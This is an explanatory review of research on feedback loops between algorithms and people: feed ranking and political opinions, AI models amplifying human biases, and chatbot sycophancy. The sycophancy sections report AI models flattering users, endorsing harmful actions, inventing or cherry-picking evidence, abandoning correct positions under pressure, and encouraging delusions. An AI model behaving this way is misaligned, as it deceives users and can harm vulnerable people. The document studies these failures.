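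### Do the results conflict?

The results of these experiments seem to conflict on whether algorithms affect politics, mostly because the experiments made different changes to the feed and measured different outcomes.

| Change | Duration | Affective polarization | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: ranked to chronological | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
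| Facebook: fewer like-minded sources | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| X: ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| X: chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | No detectable change | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| YouTube-like site: slanted instead of balanced | 15–30 minutes | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on attitudes on any of the three platforms. The X experiment was the only one that also introduced the ranked feed to people who weren't using it, and the only one that found a change in opinions. The Meta experiments didn't test that switch, so their results can't contradict this finding.

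The questions differed as well. The Meta studies looked mainly at polarization and fairly settled political attitudes, while Gauthier and colleagues also asked about events then in the news. People probably change their minds more easily about a criminal investigation that began a few months ago than about a party they have supported for twenty years.

Changing how a feed ranks posts can affect affective polarization, however. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five redesigned rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months, and they reduced affective polarization by an average of about 0.03 SD. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, equivalent to roughly two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective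 Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) also changed it by reranking hostile posts on X. The average effect in Stray and colleagues' study is about the size of the smallest effect that the Meta experiment on chronological feeds could detect, so the two results hardly conflict. Stray and colleagues' rankings also added or promoted constructive posts, which a chronological feed doesn't do.

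Researchers don't know whether switching on Facebook's algorithm for people who didn't already have a ranked feed would have changed their opinions. It might not have, since Facebook's ranked feed showed people more content from both political sides, while X's leaned towards conservative posts. A platform could find out by giving a random half of its new users a chronological feed from the day they join, before they have followed anyone on an algorithm's recommendation.

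## Can a model enlarge a human bias and teach it back to people?

A model trained on slightly biased human answers can become much more biased than the people who gave them, and other people who work with the model can then pick up some of the larger bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) demonstrated both steps in experiments with 1,401 participants. The main task had a known right answer, so the researchers could measure bias against the truth instead of comparing one feed with another.

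### One turn of the loop

Fifty people looked at arrays of 12 faces, each shown for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each array were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces came from a series of 50 that blended gradually from a sad to a happy photograph of the same person, so the researchers knew how sad each array was. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants called 53% of all the arrays more sad, a bias of 3 percentage points.

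The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these people's 5,000 answers. They tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad, and it classified 65% of them as more sad. When the researchers trained the network on the correct answers instead, it classified 96% of new arrays correctly and showed almost no bias.

Next, 50 new people judged 150 arrays on their own and called 49.9% of them more sad. For each of the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and decided whether to change their own. When the two answers differed, they switched about a third of the time. But the researchers were more interested in people's initial answers, which could not be copies because people gave them before seeing the network's. Overall, 56.3% of these initial answers were "more sad", and the share rose from 50.7% in the first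 block of 50 arrays to 61.4% in the last.

These participants had leaned slightly towards "more sad" in their first 30 arrays, but the tendency disappeared with practice, as it largely had in the original group. The network therefore brought back and enlarged a bias that people had already lost.

Human partners did not have this effect. In a parallel experiment, 50 people studied the first group's answers and then judged ten new arrays each. They called 54.8% of the arrays more sad, which was not significantly more than the first group did. People who worked with these human partners called 51.5% of arrays more sad, compared with 50.6% on their own, and their answers did not drift over time.

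The network was more biased than the human partners, and participants also knew it was an AI, so either difference could have contributed to the result. When the researchers passed the network off as a person, or the human partners as an AI, participants drifted to about 55% either way. Both the partner's answers and its label therefore seem to affect how far participants drift.

### Why the model enlarges the bias

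When a model's inputs don't help it predict the labels, it will be right most often if it gives the most common label every time. If 100 pictures have labels unrelated to their contents, 53 of them "sad" and 47 "happy", a model that guesses "sad" at random 53% of the time will match about 50.2% of the labels (0.53² + 0.47²), while one that always guesses "sad" will match 53%. Training rewards matches, so the model learns to answer "sad" for every picture, which increases the bias from 3 percentage points above an even split to 50.

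Real answers do depend on the faces, but only loosely. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of array, and people call them "sad" at these rates:

| Kind of array | People who answer "sad" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly sad | 75% | Sad |
| Slightly sad | 65% | Sad |
| Balanced | 53% | Sad |
| Slightly happy | 41% | Happy |
| Clearly happy | 31% | Happy |

People answer "sad" 53% of the time on average. A model that learns these rates perfectly and always outputs the likelier answer will output "sad" 60% of the time. The bias grows from 3 points to 10 because the model always outputs "sad" for the balanced arrays, while people answer "sad" for them only slightly more than half the time.

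Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the same network on labels with different amounts of noise, meaning inconsistency between the labels and the faces.

| Training labels | Correct labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
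| Random answers with a slight tilt | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The last three sets of labels are equally biased, so the noise must account for the different results. A small average bias in the training data is therefore a poor guide to the bias of the finished model. A developer would also need to know how consistently people applied the labels.

The enlargement also depends on the model always giving its most probable answer. If it reported that a balanced array had a 53% chance of being called sad, or called such arrays sad 53% of the time, its average would stay close to the human one. People's own answers vary in roughly this way, which may partly explain why the human partners did not enlarge the bias. Glickman and Sharot add that people draw on experience from outside the experiment, and that a model's consistency makes its bias easier for others to learn.

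### Would the bias keep growing?

These results give a rough estimate of the loop gain. The network multiplied the bias in its training data by about five, from 3.1 points to 15.3. The new participants' answers shifted by 6.4 points, or about 42% of the network's bias. The gain is therefore 5 × 0.42, or about 2.1. If the gain stayed above 1, the bias would grow with each turn of the loop.

The experiment cannot show whether the bias would keep growing, because the researchers ran only one turn of the loop and never retrained the network on the new participants' answers. The factor of five could not last, because participants' bias had reached 11 points by the last block, and five times that is more than the maximum of 50. Practice might also pull people back towards the right answer between turns, as it did when they worked alone. To find out what happens over many turns, researchers have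 to retrain the model repeatedly.

### Accurate, biased and noisy advice

A bias can also start in the algorithm, for example because its training data over-represent one group. To imitate this, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to watch 100 moving dots for a second and estimate what percentage were moving from left to right. People did this first alone and then with three simple algorithms, for 30 displays each. The first algorithm always gave the correct percentage. The second overstated it by 25 percentage points on average. The third made errors of about the same average size, but in both directions. Participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm before they saw its answer.

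With the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The noisy algorithm had no significant effect on participants' bias or average error. People evidently learned from the consistent direction of the biased algorithm's errors, since equally large errors in no consistent direction did not bias them.

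An increase of 2 points is only about 8% of the algorithm's bias, but longer exposure had a larger effect. When 50 other people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, the bias it induced grew by about a point per block and averaged 5 points. A similar group that worked only with the accurate algorithm reduced its average error by 3.6 points. The same kind of learning can therefore help people or mislead them, depending on whether the algorithm is accurate.

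Participants didn't notice how much the biased algorithm affected them. They reported that the accurate one had influenced them more, although the researchers calculated that the two had influenced them equally. This calculation is questionable because it measures an increase in bias and a reduction in error on the same scale, and because finding no difference doesn't prove the effects were equal. But participants also rated the biased algorithm's influence about the same as the noisy one's, even though only the biased one had skewed their estimates.

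### Stereotypes in images and advice

To test a widely used system, Glickman and Sharot had the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 make headshots of financial managers. White men made up 85% of the results, although only 44% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. Fifty people then completed 100 trials in which they saw six real faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Next, they viewed 100 groups of three generated images for 1.5 seconds each and repeated the task.

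Their choice of white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group of 50 people who viewed abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13).

The control group saw no pictures of people between the two tasks, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of AI images from that of any collection of photographs in which most managers are white men. Participants also knew that the images were meant to show financial managers and answered the same question soon afterwards, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The image generator had not learned from these participants, so the experiment covers only the model's effect on people, which is half of the loop.

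*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments testing whether AI advice can weaken a stereotype as well as strengthen it. The 782 participants looked at photographs of young white men and women and chose character traits that fitted their first impressions. Without recommendations, they tended to choose traits associated with the pictured person's gender. They then did the task with recommendations that they believed came from an AI analysing the faces, but that the researchers had prepared beforehand.

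Stereotypical advice made participants' choices more stereotypical. Advice that went against the stereotypes reversed the original tendency, so participants gave men more of the traits associated with women, and vice versa. But they followed this advice less readily. In the second experiment, their choices contained 46% of the bias in the stereotypical advice and 29% of the bias in the opposite advice. Participants were more reluctant to accept female-typed traits than male-typed ones for men, but accepted both kinds equally often for women.

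The gap between 46% and 29% may overstate this resistance, because the measure doesn't subtract people's initial bias. For example, if people start with 10% of the AI's bias and both kinds of advice move them equally, by 40 percentage points, they end up at 50% with stereotypical advice and at 30% in the opposite direction with the opposite advice.

In the last two experiments, the language model GPT-3.5 turned the recommended traits into short character descriptions. Participants adopted 40–45% of the bias in the counter-stereotypical descriptions and 51% in the stereotypical ones, a difference that was no longer significant. Only the counter-stereotypical advice was clearly more persuasive as descriptions than as bare traits. Descriptions based on neutral traits eliminated participants' bias in one experiment, but not in the other, where GPT-3.5's wording was less constrained.

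Participants in all four experiments could see the advice while they chose. Allan and colleagues therefore showed that people follow biased advice. They did not show that people learn from it, as those in the face experiment did.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 also have biases that people might pick up. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed models pairs of computer-generated faces that people tend to rate differently for competence, though such ratings have little or no basis in reality. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all tended to prefer the faces that people rate as more competent. The models showed the same tendency when asked whom to hire as a university president or whose start-up to invest in.

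The three newer models were usually even more biased than GPT-4o. Lehr and colleagues did not test why. Making the models choose one face from each pair could have contributed by turning a slight human preference into a nearly constant choice, as in the face experiment. They also did not test whether people who use these models adopt the bias.

### Does the bias remain after the AI is gone?

Glickman and Sharot measured people's judgements while those people were still working with the network, and did not establish how long the bias lasts. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had already studied what happens when the AI is switched off. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), they asked people to classify pictures of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on which of two colours of cell was more common. The supposed AI classified 50 of the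 60 samples correctly, but misclassified every sample with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) repeated the test with a new control group and had some participants first read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. This time, the AI was wrong about samples with 60% dark cells instead. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong.

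| Experiment | While using the AI | After it was switched off | People who had not used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, without a warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, with a warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

The task was easy, as the last column shows. In the third experiment of 2023, about 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, but many still repeated those mistakes when working without it. The bias also spread to samples the AI had never classified. When Vicente and Matute added samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells to the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 58% of these samples in the direction of its bias, while people who had not used it classified 43% that way.

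Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned a new rule from the AI, or may have stopped looking carefully and needed time to readjust. The first explanation fits their data better. Carelessness should also cause errors on samples with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones, where the difference between the colours is just as small. But the people who had used the AI misclassified only 1–2% of those.

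The effect of the warning is less certain. After the AI was switched off, people who had not read the warning made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while those who had read it did not. But the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly from each other. An earlier experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the warning helps, because people who read it made fewer errors overall.

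None of these experiments shows that the bias lasts long. Participants completed both phases in one session, which averaged about 13 minutes in the latest experiment. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and co-authors in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. That suggests something similar can happen at work, though it is hard to rule out other causes in a case study.

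In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, the psychologist Lisa Fazio said there was "real novelty" in a 2023 study's finding that people keep reproducing an AI's bias after they stop using it. Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology, praised the study's design but saw very limited implications for physicians, because it involved neither medical professionals nor real diagnostic software.

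Expertise may not protect people, however. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared AI that gives recommendations with AI that helps people examine hypotheses. In the experiment, which had 290 participants, recommendations led people to judge on less evidence, and experts were as susceptible as novices. Performance was the same with both designs but the kinds of errors differed, so a test that counted only correct answers would have missed the bias.

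### Weaknesses of the experiments

Glickman and Sharot chose ambiguous tasks, which made people more likely to defer to the AI. The first group saw each face array for half a second and judged only 63% of them correctly. The network trained on their answers was biased but slightly more accurate, at 66%, and Glickman and Sharot write that adopting its bias could be rational for someone who believes the AI is better at the task. People in the tissue experiments adopted errors they could easily have avoided, so a task doesn't have to be ambiguous for people to adopt an AI's errors. But mistakes had trivial consequences in both sets of experiments, and people might check the AI more carefully if a patient's health depended on it.

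The quality of the wider research is another reason for caution. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) reports reading hundreds of experimental papers in the field and finding small samples, weak theory and very little preregistration (committing to hypotheses and methods in advance). Fewer than a tenth of the papers had open data. Collins recommends changing one's beliefs only slightly after a striking result until independent teams have replicated it in preregistered experiments.

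The main experiments on learned bias avoid some of these faults. Glickman and Sharot published their data, as did Allan and colleagues, and Vicente and Matute preregistered all three of their 2026 experiments. Each team also repeated its own findings, but Collins asks for independent replications. The central face experiment had only 50 people in each group.

Few studies are designed to detect what people learn from an AI. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use. A common design switches the assistance on and off at random from one decision to the next. This can give misleading results, because people apply what they learned from the assisted decisions to the unassisted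 ones. If an AI has made them worse at both, comparing the two will understate the harm.

Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some people to use the algorithm throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. Comparing people who have just stopped with people who never started shows what effect remains without the algorithm. Running such a trial for months would show whether the bias in the tissue experiments lasts longer than a few minutes. But the design assumes that the algorithm stays the same. To test a full feedback loop, researchers would also have to retrain the algorithm on the participants' answers and give the new version to some groups but not others.

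## What happens to beliefs when a chatbot agrees with its user?

A chatbot that agrees with its users tends to make them more certain of what they already believed, and sometimes more extreme. Two feedback loops can contribute to this. Within a conversation, the user's claim influences the chatbot's reply, and the reply strengthens the user's belief in the claim. Across training, users' approval rewards models that agree with them, so later models may agree more readily. A chatbot can also weaken a false belief by arguing against it with good evidence.

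### How users' approval trains agreeable models

The best-documented case of the training loop is the GPT-4o update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's reward signals. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

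OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial by itself. They had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, while the ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy partly because they relied on user approval, as its training had. The small number of users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy, and the company sided with the users. If people reward agreement in both training and testing, a sycophantic model will do well on the tests.

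OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Research on other models suggests that approval explains only part of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any training on which answers people prefer, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, OLMo 3, a later stage that rewards verifiably correct answers had a larger effect, raising agreement with users' opinions from 82% to 94%.

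These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account. The open models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, whereas the GPT-4o update used ratings from ChatGPT's own users, which created a feedback loop. Approval can also affect training earlier. OpenAI says that some of its example answers come from existing models, and if those models learned to please their users, a new model can learn to do the same by imitating them. Still, Yang and colleagues give developers good reason to examine their example answers as well as their users' ratings.

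### How a conversation can strengthen a false belief

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of the loop within a conversation. The user in the model is perfectly rational in one sense: she revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose she wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. Each round has four steps:

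1. She states an opinion, which varies with how sure she is. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as two news headlines.
3. It tells her about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
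4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

In the simulations, the false belief is that vaccines are dangerous. Each true headline has a 40% chance of being alarming and a 60% chance of being reassuring. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed. An alarming headline is therefore 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous, so hearing one should multiply a user's odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. If the user starts out undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, one alarming headline raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or a 60% probability. A second raises them to 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

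She does the arithmetic correctly but treats the headlines as a random sample, when the chatbot has chosen them to agree with her. As she grows more worried, she voices the worry more often, which brings her more alarming headlines. The table shows this for chatbots that give a sycophantic answer 60% of the time, which is within the range of 50% to 70% that Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate from earlier tests of leading models.

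| Alarming headlines so far, minus reassuring ones | Her belief that vaccines are dangerous | Chance that the next headline is alarming: impartial chatbot | Sycophantic, may invent | Sycophantic, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 46% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 40% | 58% | 46% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 62% | 48% |
| 5 | 88% | 40% | 69% | 51% |
| 12 | 99% | 40% | 76% | 54% |

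The impartial chatbot shows mostly reassuring headlines whatever the user believes, so a run of alarming ones does not mislead her for long. With the chatbot that invents headlines, a single alarming one makes the next more likely to alarm her than to reassure her, and her beliefs then tend to move away from the truth. If the first few headlines had been reassuring, the same chatbot would have made her overconfident that vaccines are safe, because it is not designed to persuade her that they are dangerous.

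Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false belief. This rarely happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in about half of the conversations when every answer was sycophantic. In that case the headlines contained no information about vaccines, so the user was equally likely to become certain of the true belief or the false one. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic only 10% of the time misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

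To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of inaccuracy, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented headlines at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but the sycophantic chatbot misled more of them at every level tested, and the feedback loop accounts for the difference.

### Why truthful answers and warnings don't fully prevent it

In the model, stopping the chatbot from making things up helps a good deal, but a truthful chatbot can still choose which truths to report. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two true headlines is alarming, and the sycophantic chatbot will pick that one. If she says they are safe, it will report an alarming headline only when both are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. The last column of the table shows that she must hear five more alarming headlines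 than reassuring ones before the conversation starts to move her beliefs away from the truth, which happens by chance to a small number of users.

Another remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues had some simulated users fully understand how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its answers, but not know how often it was being sycophantic. These users had to work out whether the belief was true and how far to trust the chatbot. Many did well. When the chatbot was very sycophantic, they noticed that its answers followed their own opinions and stopped learning from it, so they stayed undecided.

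A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to detect. If a user voices a worry and hears alarming news, the chatbot may be flattering her or the news may really be bad, and a few such answers aren't enough to tell which. When 10% to 50% of the answers were sycophantic, warned users therefore still became certain of the false belief more often than with an impartial chatbot. When the two remedies were combined, the truthful sycophant unexpectedly misled warned users more often than the one that invented headlines, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

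But a warned user is in little danger. A general result in probability theory implies that someone who starts undecided and understands the chatbot this well will wrongly become 99% certain in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The much higher rates in the simulations come from users who wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter at this scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

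The model also leaves out much of what protects people, since the user can't ask a friend, look something up or stop talking. In the main simulations she starts at 50%, which is plausible for a doubt about a flu shot but not for the belief that the world is a simulation. If she started at 1%, she would voice the idea only about once in a hundred rounds at first, and she would need 23 more supporting answers than opposing ones to reach 99%. The model explains how a real doubt can become certainty better than how somebody comes to take a bizarre idea seriously.

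### What agreement does to people's judgement

Experiments show that a chatbot's agreement affects people even after a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) examines "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim.

They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of actions that involved deception, illegality or other harm. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, is about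 the average of these three results, so it appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio.

The human rate of endorsement for the Reddit posts was 0% because the researchers selected posts on which the community had agreed that the poster was wrong. A random person reading the same posts might side with some of the posters. But the researchers also checked their results against other human judgements, and the finding that the models endorsed plainly harmful actions doesn't depend on the Reddit comparison.

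They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The Decoder reproduced two of these conversations, both about leaving a sibling out. The sycophantic chatbot validated the decision and praised the user's communication, while the other called the exclusion unjustified and raised the sibling's perspective.

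The table shows how the sycophantic version changed people's ratings on a 7-point scale, compared with the critical one.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

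The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than a chatbot can tell them. The replies affected what participants wrote to the other person as well as their ratings. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but did not significantly change either measure.

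People also rated the affirming version's answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted it more. In the live experiment, they were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. A company that trains its models on ratings or return visits would therefore have reason to make them more sycophantic. But the experiments measured intentions right after one conversation, and the researchers did not follow participants to see whether they came back or stayed estranged from the other person.

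The researchers also had no neutral group and compared affirmation only with criticism. Some of the gap may therefore come from critical replies making people more willing to apologise, rather than from sycophantic replies making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to build.

A study of political opinions, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), did include a control group. The first of its three experiments had 1,083 participants, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). The control group talked to GPT-4o about cats and dogs, while the other participants discussed gun control with it. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm some of these participants'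 views, question others' and behave as usual with the rest. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. They also inflated people's belief that they are better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. The chatbots that questioned people's views made attitudes less extreme and less certain. These results match the pattern in the model by Chandra and colleagues, and the third experiment, with 1,183 people, matches it even more closely. There, some chatbots presented facts on one side while others only validated or disagreed. Attitudes became more extreme because of the one-sided facts, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A company could therefore make its chatbot less effusive and the chatbot could still entrench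 opinions.

Participants viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. General warnings about biased chatbots are therefore less useful, because a user who looks for bias may see it in the chatbot that disagrees with her.

### Delusional beliefs after long conversations

Journalists and support groups have described much more serious outcomes, which they often call "AI psychosis" or "delusional spiralling". Chandra and colleagues recount the *New York Times* report on Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men kept spiralling even after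 they came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them.

By the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 accounts of people developing delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Press reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths, and families had filed five wrongful death lawsuits. These reports establish that chatbots have encouraged delusions as they formed, but not how common this is, because people come forward for many reasons and nobody knows how many similar cases go unreported.

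Estimates of frequency come mostly from the chatbot companies. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. It also reported that more than 1.2 million users a week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, a figure quoted in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026). These figures measure how many people in distress use the product. They would be high for any service with hundreds of millions of users, even one that did no harm or helped most of these people.

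Neither kind of evidence can show whether the chatbot causes the delusion. Someone entering a manic or psychotic episode may sleep less, write for hours and seek out a listener that is always available, in which case the illness explains the long conversations. The chatbot may still make the episode worse by agreeing, or delay treatment. It might also trigger an episode in a person who would otherwise have stayed well. A case report with a chat log can show that the chatbot endorsed a delusion, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the contribution of chatbots to the reported harms remains uncertain, and call for independent studies that follow users over time.

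Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions in an experiment, but they could randomly assign users to a more or less sycophantic version of a chatbot already on the market and count crises in each group. A company that planned to reduce sycophancy for everyone could do this by giving the new version to randomly chosen users first. If crises fell first among those users, that would be much stronger evidence that sycophancy causes crises than any number of case reports.

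### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

Recent models resist users' delusions better than GPT-4o did, but many still give in when a user keeps insisting. *DelusionEval* (2026), a set of tests for behaviour linked to delusions, includes a score for endorsing them, on which GPT-4o got 36.7, Claude Opus 4.7 got 12.3 and GPT-5.4 got 1.2. Progress has not been steady, since GPT-4 Turbo, which predates GPT-4o, got 18.5.

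*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a persistent user. A language model played the user, who was confidently mistaken, never gave way and made a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. Some conversations began with a question that assumed something false, others with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. The researchers counted a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false claim as its own view, without qualification, or failed to state the correct position at the start. Failures at the start were rare in the models discussed below.

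| Model | False assumption: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but on the twelfth turn it agreed with the user, even though its written reasoning on that turn identified agreement as a lie. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases where the model gave in, so better knowledge alone would not have prevented these failures. Emotional appeals weakened the models' positions most often.

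Few real users argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. They are more relevant to the long, insistent exchanges in the case reports. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own results, though a human annotator agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample of 100. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

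The trend over several years looks worse than the scores for delusions suggest. Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian news report *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. But three weaknesses grew, including the tendency to agree with the user. Developers may be fixing the most dangerous kind, agreement with delusions, while milder kinds persist because people like them.

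### When conversation corrects a belief

The best evidence that chatbots can weaken false beliefs comes from Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

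In this conversation, the chatbot tailored its evidence to what the person had said, as a sycophantic chatbot would, but it chose evidence against the belief. In a follow-up, the same team found that the effect disappeared when they stopped the chatbot from using facts and evidence. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that facts did more than validation to make attitudes extreme. Evidence can therefore strengthen or weaken a belief. A later study led by Costello found that GPT-4o, when stripped of its safeguards and told to argue for a conspiracy theory, could raise belief in it about as effectively as it could lower it.

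A conversation can correct a belief or entrench it, depending largely on how the chatbot selects its evidence. Even accurate facts tend to entrench a belief when they are selected to match the user's opinion. If the selection instead reflects the evidence as a whole, a mistaken user will hear mostly reasons to change her mind, provided that the chatbot doesn't start agreeing with her when she pushes back.

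Some people ask a chatbot a question without offering an opinion, and adopt whatever it answers. Researchers call this belief offloading, because people rely on the chatbot instead of forming the belief themselves. The chatbot has little to agree with, so the main danger is that its answer is wrong or slanted. It can still be sycophantic if the question's wording implies an opinion, as "why are vaccines dangerous?" does.

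Correction also requires people to keep listening. Costello and colleagues paid participants to finish a conversation with a chatbot that disagreed with them. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments consistently preferred a chatbot that agreed with them when given a choice.

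## How do these loops affect people's emotions?

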